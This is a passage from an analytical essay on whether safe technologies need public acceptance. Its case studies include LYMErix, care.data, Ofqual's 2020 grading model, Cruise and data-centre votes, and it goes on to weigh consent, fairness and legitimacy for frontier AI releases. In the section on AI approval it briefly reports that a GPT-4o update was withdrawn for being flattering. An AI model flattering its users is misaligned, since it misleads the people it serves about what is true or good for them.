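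Patient groups also had a long-standing dispute with the experts, because many members believed they had a chronic form of Lyme disease that most specialists did not recognise. The trial counted only narrowly defined cases, so a successful vaccine seemed to confirm the specialists' view of the illness. The president of the Lyme Disease Foundation, which had received support from SmithKline Beecham, spoke passionately for the vaccine in 1998 but called for its immediate recall in 2001.

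The FDA never withdrew LYMErix's licence, but the manufacturer stopped selling the vaccine in February 2002, citing poor sales. Opposition was only one reason sales were poor. Lyme disease is rare in most of the United States and usually treatable, the vaccine was not licensed for children under 15, and the government's vaccine advisers said only that people at high risk should consider it. Aronowitz thinks much of the weak demand was predictable. Low sales, to which opponents contributed, also made it harder to find out whether their safety concerns were right, because the company's follow-up study had too few vaccinated patients to detect a rare harm.

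The lawsuits ended in 2003 with a settlement that covered the lawyers' fees but paid no compensation for injuries. There was still no approved human vaccine against Lyme disease in August 2026, when the European regulator accepted an application for one from Pfizer and Valneva (Everson, 2026, *Pfizer and Valneva’s application for Lyme disease vaccine candidate validated by EMA*). The new vaccine leaves out the part of the protein suspected of causing arthritis.

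### The objections compared

Sorting the objections takes some judgement, since a single complaint can be about both danger and fairness. The Oxnard row relies partly on Lathrop's general account of why people reject such sites. A dash means the objection was not prominent.

| Project | Danger | Distrust of the operator | Unfair distribution | Exclusion from the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwentendorf | Dangers of nuclear energy | – | – | Campaigners demanded a say until the government held a referendum |
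| Shoreham | Neighbours could not escape after an accident | County officials sued LILCO for $8.7 billion | – | The regulator changed its rules to license the plant without local cooperation |
| Oxnard | A burning gas cloud could kill tens of thousands | The city commissioned its own risk study | Residents bore the risk while all California used the gas | Residents had little control over their exposure |
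| Brent Spar | Pollution of the deep sea | Claims that toxic waste was hidden on board | – | Much of the documentation was classified |
| LYMErix | Arthritis from the vaccine | The label left out a theoretical risk | – | Patients did not know that safety questions remained open |

People feared a danger in all five cases, so none shows the public rejecting a project it considered safe. In all five, people also objected to how the decision was made or to what was kept from the public. Proving that a project was safe would have addressed only the fear of danger. The table cannot show whether that would have been enough, because no operator convinced its opponents that its project was safe.

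Only Brent Spar and LYMErix have produced much direct evidence about the danger. Opponents seem to have been largely wrong about it in both cases, but two cases are far too few to establish how often the public is wrong. The other three projects might have been safe for fifty years or caused a disaster in the first year. When opposition stops a project before it starts, there is no operating record to show whether the objection was justified.

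These five cases cannot show how often opposition succeeds, because the list includes only projects that opposition stopped. They also cannot show how reliably the public opposes dangerous projects rather than safe ones. That would require comparing them with opposed projects that went ahead and with dangerous products that the public accepted, such as asbestos and leaded petrol.

This list probably makes the public look more mistaken than it is. When evidence proves opponents right early enough, the regulator or the manufacturer often stops the project, so it isn't counted as one that public opposition stopped. In 1999, for example, the makers of RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus in infants, withdrew it after doctors found that it caused a bowel obstruction in one or two children per 10,000.

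## AI and data projects that lost public acceptance after approval

In early December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union required companies to obtain approval before releasing a frontier AI model. China requires a security assessment for some AI services, but not for the underlying models. The closest evidence about approved projects that lost public acceptance therefore comes from projects involving medical records, exam grades, robotaxis and data centres.

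### Whether frontier models need approval

American policy rests on an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have advanced enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The section of the order that sets out this process explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have required a licence through this order, because it invokes no statute that would allow him to.

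Events soon cast doubt on whether the arrangement was "voluntary". On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank with different politics, also describes the arrangement as licensing in all but name. A White House official denied this, telling reporters that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Compliance Week.

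Outsiders could not easily settle the dispute because the government kept the testing framework's rules secret. It finalised them in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. They were still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not tell, including which models the framework covered.

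The companies made further promises on 29 September, when they agreed to independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that they are to hire the auditors by 31 December. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the pact as a continuation of self-regulation. California, New York and Illinois have binding laws, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that these focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

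In Europe, companies that provide models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and notify the European Commission, though this notification is not a request for permission.

China comes closest to requiring approval. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services open to the Chinese public, but not research or internal tools. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before it launches. By the end of February 2026, 796 services had completed the filing, according to Digital Policy Alert. Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that many firms now only register,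 with Matt Sheehan, who found that officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe.

The removal of Fable is a poor example of lost public acceptance because the American government acted on its own security fears. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 after public complaints, but no authority had approved it.

### care.data

In 2013 NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, planned to copy information from family doctors' records every month and link it to hospital records. The programme, care.data, would have collected diagnoses, prescriptions and referrals, along with each patient's NHS number, date of birth and postcode. Researchers and health planners could have used the linked records to find out, for example, which treatments kept people out of hospital. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 allowed a national data body to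 require doctors to provide the records. The programme did not need patients' consent, although they could opt out.

The leaflet NHS England sent to households in January 2014 did not mention the name care.data or include an opt-out form, and in a BBC poll that February only 29% of adults remembered receiving it. Many people who had not opted out had probably never made a choice. On 18 February, after protests from doctors' organisations and privacy campaigners, NHS England postponed the programme for six months. Days later the *Daily Telegraph* reported that an earlier NHS body had given 13 years of hospital data to an actuarial society, which used it to help insurers price cover for critical illness. The government closed care.data in July 2016, after a review by Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian.

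Pam Carter, Graeme Laurie and Mary Dixon-Woods analysed the failure in a 2015 paper, *The social licence for research*. They accept that care.data had legal authority. In their view, people cooperate with medical research when they believe that it is reciprocal, does not exploit them and serves the public good, and a programme can obey the law without convincing anyone of this. They found three weaknesses in care.data:

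- The assurances that NHS England offered gave people too little reason to trust the programme.
- Patients had told their doctors things in confidence, and the programme changed the doctor's role from keeping those secrets to passing them on.
- It was unclear whether the programme was a public good, partly because commercial companies might get the data.

Some of the opposition was about danger. A postcode and a date of birth can be enough to identify someone, and the insurance story was a specific, checkable example of a use that patients had not expected. Stronger security would have reduced that danger, but it would not have satisfied a patient who thought the government had no right to share what they told their doctor. Carter and colleagues treat this second objection as the central one.

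Their explanation came after the event, and they did not test what would have happened under better terms. In Wales, by comparison, the SAIL Databank at Swansea University had been linking doctors' and hospital records for research since 2007 without a similar revolt. Doctors' practices chose whether to join, and a panel of members of the public advised on how researchers used the data. Wales is much smaller and the project attracted less attention, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it counts against the idea that people simply refuse to let researchers link their records.

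The English health service tried again in 2021 with a similar programme. More than a million people opted out in a single month, and the government postponed that one too. The harm from these losses is hard to see, because nobody can identify the patients whom the missing research would have helped.

### The 2020 A-level algorithm

A-levels are the exams that decide most university places in England. The government cancelled them in March 2020 because of COVID-19. Teachers instead estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject from strongest to weakest. Ministers had asked Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep results in line with earlier years. Ofqual expected the teachers' estimates to be generous, so it built a statistical model to adjust them.

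For most classes the model ignored the teacher's grades and used only the ranking. It first worked out what share of the class should get each grade:

share = C + r × (q − p)

C is the share of the school's students who got that grade in the subject in recent years, q is the share that earlier exam results would predict for this year's class, p is the share they would predict for those past students, and r is the fraction of this year's class whose earlier results Ofqual could find. Suppose 20% of a school's past students got an A or better, earlier results predict 30% for this year's class and 25% for the past students, and r is 0.8. The share is then 20% + 0.8 × (30% − 25%) = 24%, or six students in a class of 25. The top six students in the ranking get an A or better, and the seventh gets a lower grade regardless of how good her work was.

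Students received their results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of teachers' grades, about 280,000, and raised 2.2%. Most of the lowered grades fell by one grade, but 3.5% of all grades fell by two or more.

Strong students at schools with weak past results risked losing the most, because the model allotted those schools few top grades. The model kept teachers' grades for classes of about five or fewer and gave them some weight in classes of up to about 15, because small classes had too little past data for reliable statistics. Teachers' grades were generous on average, so this favoured small classes, which are more common in private schools. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Among the poorest third of students, the share with a C or better was 10.4 points lower than their teachers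 had proposed, compared with 8.3 points among the richest third.

Students protested outside the Department for Education, and on 17 August, four days after the results, Ofqual and the government abandoned the model. Each student kept the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's grade.

Part of the objection was about danger, because a wrong grade harms a student who loses a university place. This concern was well founded, since when Ofqual tested its model on 2019 data, the model reproduced the exact grade for only about 60% of students in a typical subject, although most of the errors were of a single grade. But ordinary exam marking is also less exact than most people assume, and the error rate alone might not have led to the model's withdrawal.

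The fairness objection would have applied even to a more accurate model. A student could reasonably object to having her grade limited by the results of strangers who had attended her school, even if the forecast was usually right. Ofqual had consulted on its principles that spring, received more than 12,000 responses and found broad support for its aims. But respondents had agreed to those principles before they could see how any particular student would be affected, so their support was poor evidence that they would accept the outcome.

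Ofqual also both developed and judged the model, so nobody independent had approved it. The Royal Statistical Society had offered two experts in April, but they declined to join after Ofqual asked for a confidentiality agreement that the society thought would stop them from commenting publicly.

Replacing the model with teachers' estimates also caused problems. The share of grades at A or above rose from about 25% in 2019 to 38%, and more students met the conditions of their offers than some universities had room for. Teachers' estimates may also be biased. The protest exposed defects in the model but did not show that teachers' estimates were more accurate.

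### Cruise in San Francisco

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use the roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may charge passengers. On 10 August 2023 the commission voted three to one to let the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. General Motors owned most of Cruise.

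City officials had opposed the expansion. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, reported 55 times that year that robotaxis had interfered with firefighters, for example by stopping in front of a fire engine. Some residents disabled the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Their complaints were about both the danger and who had the authority to decide. A state commission had overruled the city, which had no power to refuse what its own fire department considered a hazard. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet.

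On 2 October a human driver hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misread the collision as an impact from the side and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It found that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

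According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials video only up to the first stop, and they learned of the dragging later from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection had interrupted it in some meetings and staff had not pointed out the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no deliberate plan to deceive them. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and it paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

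The regulator suspended Cruise's service on grounds of safety and honesty, so public opposition does not explain the suspension. The suspension also does not prove that the public had been right. The same people had objected to Waymo, which received its permission in the same vote, kept it, and went on to build a much better crash record than human drivers. Because the objection applied equally to both companies, people could not use it to tell which one was dangerous.

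The fire department's reports were better evidence than general unease because each described a time, a place and a fault that engineers could investigate. They would have been even more useful if expressed as a rate per mile for each company. None of them predicted that a car would drag someone, and a regulator could learn of the dragging only if the company gave a full account. After October, the DMV had reason to doubt everything else Cruise had reported, including the evidence behind its permits.

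### Data centres that lost their permission

Most of the data centres that opposition has stopped never had permission. Project Blue, near Tucson, is a borderline case because Pima County had agreed to sell the land, but the original plan never had all the approvals it needed. In August 2025 Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing the site. The four projects below had formal permission, and two of them received it before the recent AI boom.

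| Project | Permission | What happened next | Immediate reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Zeewolde, Netherlands | Town council vote, December 2021 | Meta cancelled it in July 2022 | Loss of local and national political support |
| Google, Santiago, Chile | Environmental permit, 2020 | A court partly reversed the permit in February 2024, and Google restarted the design | The permit had not properly considered climate change and the water supply |
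| Digital Gateway, Virginia | Rezoning, December 2023 | A judge voided the rezoning in August 2025 | The county had not given proper notice of the hearing |
| Iver, England | Ministerial permission, July 2025 | The government conceded in January 2026 that a court should quash it | Errors over the need for an environmental assessment |

Digital Gateway was by far the largest of the four projects. Two developers wanted to build up to 37 data centres on about 2,100 acres beside the Manassas battlefield, a Civil War site in Prince William County. Residents worried about noise, power lines, water and the historic landscape. Some campaigned to recall members of the county board, and the board's chair, Ann Wheeler, lost her party's primary in June 2023 to an opponent of the project. She was still in office that December, when the board voted four to three to approve the rezoning after a hearing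 of about 27 hours.

The judge ruled for the neighbours who sued because the county had failed to advertise the hearing properly, so they did not have to prove that the data centres would harm them. The developers appealed. The ruling bears directly on whether the decision was legitimate, because residents who do not hear about a meeting in time cannot influence its outcome, but it is not evidence about noise or water. The vote itself also raises a problem of legitimacy, although it was legal, because an outgoing board approved the project just after its chair had lost her job over it.

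At Iver, beside the M25 motorway, ministers approved a data centre that the local council had refused. Two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, then challenged the permission in court. Their case concerned danger in the broad sense, since the environmental assessment that officials had skipped would have examined the data centre's emissions and energy use. The government conceded that the decision to skip the assessment was unlawful, but this did not show what an assessment would have found.

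Three months after the Zeewolde council approved Meta's data centre by 11 votes to 8, a local party that opposed it came first in the municipal elections. The Dutch Senate also asked the national government, which owned part of the land, not to cooperate for the time being. No court had intervened and Meta still had its zoning when it gave up, so this is the clearest of the four cases of a company that kept its legal permission but lost public acceptance.

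### The November 2026 votes

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on dozens of local measures to restrict data centres. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 measures in 10 states. The industry lost 40 of them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) gives a slightly lower number of measures but also reports only one industry win, in Harwood, North Dakota. The other measures either banned construction or halted planned facilities. Across all the measures, 77% of voters opposed data centres.

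These votes are stronger evidence of refusal than a poll because they have legal consequences and depend less on a pollster's wording. They are weaker evidence about the country as a whole because more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so voting mostly took place where opponents had already organised. Forty measures is also a small number in a country with more than 19,000 towns and cities. Most of the measures restricted future building, so they should not count as 40 approved projects that lost their permission.

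Electricity bills seem to have been the most common complaint. Jamil Davis, who organised voters in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people raised utility bills and data centres almost every time. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also lists complaints about local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure.

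In Texas the argument was largely about public money. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that James Talarico, who won the Senate race, wants to end a sales-tax exemption for data centres that costs the state a projected $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed the same officials closing schools for lack of money and "giving billions to data centers". Voters with that complaint would object to the subsidy even if data centres were harmless.

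Complaints about pollution are more directly about danger. Mahoney traces much of the national movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from Elon Musk's xAI data centre and the lack of public oversight. Davis argues that developers choose marginalised and predominantly Black communities for data centres, a complaint about both the harm and who bears it. Inspectors can measure the turbines' emissions, but reducing them would not settle whether Memphis residents should have had a say.

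President Trump backed rapid construction at a September meeting with AI executives and promised that the companies would benefit the places where they build, according to The Straits Times. But five weeks later, voters in almost every town with a measure on the ballot chose restrictions.

### Whether opponents object to the building or to AI

Some of the opposition is clearly to the buildings rather than to AI. Residents of Zeewolde were fighting Meta's data centre a year before ChatGPT was released, and the Digital Gateway dispute also began before the release. A data centre that used a lot of power and water for ordinary data storage would raise many of the same objections.

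Concern about AI itself probably explains some of the opposition too. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for banning local data centres fell by 19 points when voters could choose regulated ones instead, although the proposed regulations didn't address noise or water. The drop suggests that a sizeable minority of voters wanted a ban partly because they wanted AI under control, though some may just have liked having a compromise option.

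The two objections are also hard to separate because of what a town can legally control. It can refuse planning permission for a data centre but has no say over the release of a model, so a resident who fears what AI will do to jobs may vote against the data centre because it is the only part of the industry the town controls. That vote is counted the same way as one from a neighbour who likes chatbots but fears a higher electricity bill.

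A survey experiment could separate objections to the building from objections to AI. Researchers would describe the same building to everyone, with the same noise, water use and effect on bills. They would tell a random half that it would train AI models and the other half that it would store hospital records. If 70% opposed the AI version and 65% opposed the hospital version, most of the objection would be to the building. If only 40% opposed the hospital version, AI would account for a large part of the objection, and cheaper electricity for the neighbours would not address that part.

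## Is public acceptance required even when a system is safe?

A safe AI system probably does not need majority approval. There is a stronger case for requiring a fair procedure, in which the people affected can object and someone other than the company can stop the system. A patient who objected to care.data on principle would have objected however secure the records were. Whether anyone owes that patient an answer is a moral question, and the main arguments for owing one are based on consent, fairness and authority.

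"Safe" here means that the risk is below some limit, because no useful system is free of risk.

### Consent to risks that people cannot avoid

The argument from consent runs as follows:

1. Nobody may expose other people to a serious risk without their consent.
2. Releasing a powerful AI system exposes people to serious risks that they cannot avoid.
3. Therefore, nobody may release such a system without the consent of the people it exposes.

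Medicine makes the first premise attractive, since a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses. Risk managers also already use consent as a standard. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, list it beside numerical limits and the rule that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". They point out that each standard reflects a rarely stated ethical view. A numerical limit mostly concerns total harm and benefit, while a consent rule protects the individual.

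The second premise is true of some systems. Someone who chooses not to use a chatbot still can't opt out of the effects if a stranger uses one to attack the local hospital's computers.

If the system is safe, however, the second premise is false, because the risk is no longer serious. Deleting "serious" from both premises would fix this but make the first premise too strong. Drivers expose pedestrians to small risks every day without asking them, and few people think this wrongs the pedestrians. British nuclear regulation treats a yearly risk of death below one in a million as "broadly acceptable" for a member of the public, whether or not everyone living near the plant has agreed to it.

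Small risks to individuals can add up. If a model gave each of 8 billion people a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year, about 8,000 people a year would die. No single person would have much to complain of, but it is hard to believe that a company could properly decide alone to impose that risk. A rule about individual consent does not capture this problem well, because the problem is the scale of the decision and who makes it.

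### How fair is safe enough?

Debates about technology in the 1970s and 1980s often began with the question "How safe is safe enough?" Rayner and Cantor (1987), in *How Fair Is Safe Enough?*, proposed asking about fairness instead. They wanted to know whether the people who bear a risk accept the way their consent was sought, whether they accept the rules on who pays if something goes wrong, and whether the institutions in charge deserve trust. The argument can be put like this:

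1. Two systems can be equally safe overall but differ in who suffers the harm, who pays for it and who had a say.
2. These differences affect whether it is right to deploy a system.
3. Therefore, showing that a system is safe does not show that it is right to deploy it.

Suppose two AI systems for public housing each wrongly reject 100 of 10,000 applicants. The first spreads its mistakes evenly. The second makes 80 of its mistakes among the 200 disabled applicants, so it wrongly rejects 40% of that group and only 0.2% of everyone else. Both have an error rate of 1%, but the second is plainly worse.

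I think the argument is sound, but it shows only that a deployment must be fair, not that the public must accept it. The council could correct the second system without asking anyone, and a majority might accept it uncorrected because the mistakes fall on other people. People also disagree about what counts as consent. An economist may see consent in what people buy, a civil servant may think that an elected parliament consents on their behalf, and a campaigner may want each community to decide for itself. Requiring a deployment to be fair does not settle which of them is right.

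### Why good performance does not confer authority

Abiri's argument does not depend on risk, so it applies to safe systems as well as dangerous ones:

1. AI systems that rank speech, screen applicants or sort claims exercise power over people.
2. Power is legitimate only if the people subject to it recognise it as rightful.
3. People do not recognise power as rightful merely because it works well.
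4. Therefore, an AI system can work well without its power being legitimate.

The first premise fits some uses better than others. A model exercises power over housing applicants when it ranks them, but hardly any over someone it helps write a letter. Abiri would therefore reserve the strictest requirements for systems that significantly affect speech, opportunities, or legal and administrative decisions. Frontier models are hard to classify because the same model may both rank applicants and help write letters.

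Abiri's main evidence for the third premise is the public revolt against social media companies. Meta tried to answer its critics with the Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts. In Abiri's view, such a body can make moderation less arbitrary but cannot justify Meta's power to moderate at all.

Social media is not a clean test, because many critics also believe it harmed teenagers or elections, so they may be complaining about its performance. An occupying army is a clearer case. It might run the water supply better than the government it replaced, but few people would think this gave it a right to rule.

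The second premise needs more support. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean perceived legitimacy, so the argument is mainly a prediction that people will resist a system whose authority they do not recognise. *The Social Contract for AI* (Snyder Caron and Gupta, 2020) similarly predicts that reckless adoption of AI could cause a backlash lasting decades. The risk of resistance is a good reason for a prudent company to seek acceptance, but it gives no reason to a company that expects no serious resistance.

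The claim that even a safe system morally requires public acceptance depends on a further premise, that it is wrong to hold significant power over people without an authorisation they could reasonably recognise. Most supporters of democracy would agree with this premise. Joseph Raz might not, because in his account authority does not normally depend on consent.

Abiri offers three principles for giving AI systems the authority they lack:

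- Integration means making the rules in a place that people already treat as authoritative, such as a legislature or a regulator. The housing council would set the ranking criteria in a public meeting instead of leaving them to the software company, and residents would know whom to petition for a change.
- Familiarity means that ordinary people can find the rules, understand what the system does and predict its decisions well enough to act. The council would publish a rulebook in plain language and a record of every change.
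- Contestation means that someone affected by a decision can challenge it and get a prompt, impartial review, with an explanation and a remedy if it was wrong. The reviewer would need access to the system's records, and the company could not choose which cases the reviewer heard.

These principles concern how people make the rules and correct mistakes, and none of them requires most people to like the system. This makes them easier to defend than a public veto.

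### Objections to a public veto

If every exposed person had to agree, almost nothing would go ahead. A frontier model may affect billions of people, and even a town would rarely agree unanimously. If each person independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of refusing, a village of 1,000 people would agree unanimously about 37% of the time, and a town of 10,000 about once in 22,000 attempts.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives perhaps the best reply in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but allows exposure that is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Pedestrians can accept the risk from other people's cars because they also benefit from roads and deliveries. A model whose benefits went mostly to its owners, while everyone shared the risk of misuse, might fail this test even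 if the risk were low. On this view, individuals have no veto, but exposing them to risk still requires a justification that each of them could accept.

Requiring a majority instead avoids the problem of the lone objector, but majorities can be misinformed. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch et al., 2024) surveyed 400 American voters and 120 AI experts about 18 possible harms. The voters thought the harms were more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and were more inclined to slow AI development. The study could not determine which group was closer to the truth. Voters may be too alarmed by vivid dangers such as terrorism, while experts may have an incentive to play down risks that their own work creates.

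People are entitled to make their own mistakes, so a patient may refuse a safe operation for a silly reason. That entitlement is a weaker defense of a majority's mistakes, because a majority decides for everyone. Majorities can also be unjust even when they are well informed. Nine hundred residents who will never need public housing could vote for a system that treats the 100 applicants badly, or vote down one that would help them. The applicants therefore need rights that do not depend on winning the vote.

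People harmed by delaying robotaxis are easy to overlook because nobody knows in advance who they will be, so they cannot ask for robotaxis at a hearing. By Waymo's figures, a city that kept the company's cars out for as many miles as they have driven so far might have about 55 more serious crashes.

Waiting for the public to accept a safe system can allow deaths that the system would have prevented. One reply is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, but this becomes less convincing as the number of preventable deaths rises. It would be better to make the procedure quick and give the likely beneficiaries a voice, without leaving out the people who object. A hearing on robotaxis, for example, could include someone whose job is to speak for future crash victims, and a deadline would stop opponents from winning merely by prolonging the process.

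The hardest objection to answer seems to be that elected governments may already supply the authority. Voters authorise governments to make decisions about bridges and medicines without a referendum on each one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that in aviation a regulator, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The American limit for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing is one in a billion per hour of flight. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are also the most legitimate bodies to set limits for AI. If a regulator had set a limit after a proper consultation and found that a model met it, it is hard to see why the public would also need to vote on the model.

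The reply is that a government gives authority only to decisions it has made. If a legislature has never considered how much catastrophic risk is tolerable, it has not authorised a company to decide. A company might say that it can do whatever the law does not forbid. That is reasonable for a product that mainly affects its buyers, but less reasonable for one that endangers other people.

National governments also cannot speak for people in other countries. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey, more than half of both voters and experts wanted treaties, intergovernmental bodies and non-governmental organisations to manage the risks of advanced AI. Only about 26% of voters and 15% of experts would have left this to technology companies.

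People can believe that a power is legitimate when it is not. Abiri cites research in China, where the outward forms of law made policies seem more legitimate even without independent courts or guaranteed rights. This was true even of controversial policies such as censorship of online speech. A company could presumably gain some of the same apparent legitimacy by publishing an official-looking rulebook that changed nothing, a danger Abiri calls "legitimacy-washing".

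A supporter of public acceptance can reply that belief still matters when people know the facts and can see that objecting makes a difference. But then these conditions make the power rightful more than the belief itself does. This suggests that companies and governments should have to meet the conditions whether or not the public approves.

### A power to object without majority approval

An intermediate position keeps much of what is right in both the arguments and the objections. On this view, a company or authority may deploy a system that exercises significant power over people, or exposes them to more than a trivial risk, only if:

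- the people affected can learn the important facts before the decision
- they can object, and someone independent of the developer has to answer them with reasons
- whoever answers has the power to delay, change or stop the deployment

The last condition distinguishes a power to object from ordinary consultation. Ofqual consulted widely on its plans for A-level grades, but no outside body could block the model. A body with that power could have demanded, before the results came out, to see how individual students would fare.

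*Who Can Say No?* (2026) addresses a similar question within organisations. It proposes that every company that builds or uses frontier AI state who can stop a deployment, rather than just recommend stopping it, and name who is responsible for going ahead. Its model is a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any one station holds the rocket. That rule works because each controller has a narrow duty and the knowledge to carry it out. If every member of the public had the same power, the problem of unanimous consent would return. But it would make sense for an outside body to also name the person responsible for an approval, so that objectors know whom to hold responsible.

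The intermediate position has drawbacks. Well-funded opponents can use every right of objection to cause delay, and the industry may come to control the body that hears objections. People who think democracy means majority rule will also find the position too weak, because the body could approve a system that 90% of the public still rejected after a fair hearing, provided that it gave its reasons. The best answer is that voters can replace the government that appointed the body, or pass a law that gives them a binding vote. At Zwentendorf the majority did decide the matter, because Austria's parliament had left the decision to a referendum.

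### What company safety frameworks and state laws require

AI companies have made almost no commitment to ask the public how much risk is tolerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. One of its 65 criteria is whether a company consults the public on its risk tolerance, or seeks guidance from regulators where it is available.

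| Company | Consulting the public or regulators about tolerable risk | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 33% |
| G42 | 0% | 24% |
| Meta | 0% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 18% |
| Amazon | 0% | 18% |
| xAI | 0% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 16% |
| Magic | 0% | 11% |
| Naver | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 8% |

Google DeepMind earned even its 10% for saying that it draws on "relevant high-quality research" and "information shared through industry forums", not for consulting the public. By my calculation from the published weights, a company that went from 0% to 100% on this criterion would gain less than one percentage point overall, so neglect of the public does not explain the low overall scores.

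These scores are based on what companies have promised in writing, and their actual practice may be better. In 2023, for example, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for an experimental model. But those rules concerned how the model should behave, not how much risk of catastrophe people would tolerate.

It would be hard to consult the public on tolerable risk now because the companies have not clearly stated what risks they would be asking people to accept. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies expresses its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for instance, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept.

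American state laws do not fill the gap. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and New York's RAISE Act, as amended by a New York State Senate bill (2026), impose very similar duties on large frontier developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois's SB 315 as largely modelled on those two laws, with annual independent audits added. The audits begin in 2028, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

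| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Published report on each new model | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required from 2028 |
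| Public consent to a release | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The California and New York laws both state that public trust would benefit from access to information about frontier AI. But developers in either state may publish the report on a new model when they release it, so people may first read about its risks when it is already in use. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state, and each developer must give them a way to get in touch, but neither right obliges anyone to reconsider a release. Both states exempt incident reports from public-records laws and publish only anonymised summaries, which makes it harder for people to find evidence for an objection to a particular model.

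New York comes closest to requiring permission, because a large developer must file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there. But the statement only has to give details such as the company's addresses, main owners and contacts. The law does not provide for the state to approve the model, and it does not let residents sue a developer for breaking the law.

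Illinois checks companies more closely but gives local communities less room to refuse AI. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law overrides local regulation of AI. If most Chicago residents rejected a model, the city probably could not pass its own rules against it.

The reporting rules have democratic authority because elected legislatures passed all three laws. That authority does not extend to any particular release, because each developer still defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and makes the final decision about whether to release.

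### Two questions to ask before a release

Insufficient safety and lack of authorisation are each a reason to stop a release, but the remedies differ. A company can fix a dangerous model by itself, but someone else has to authorise the release.

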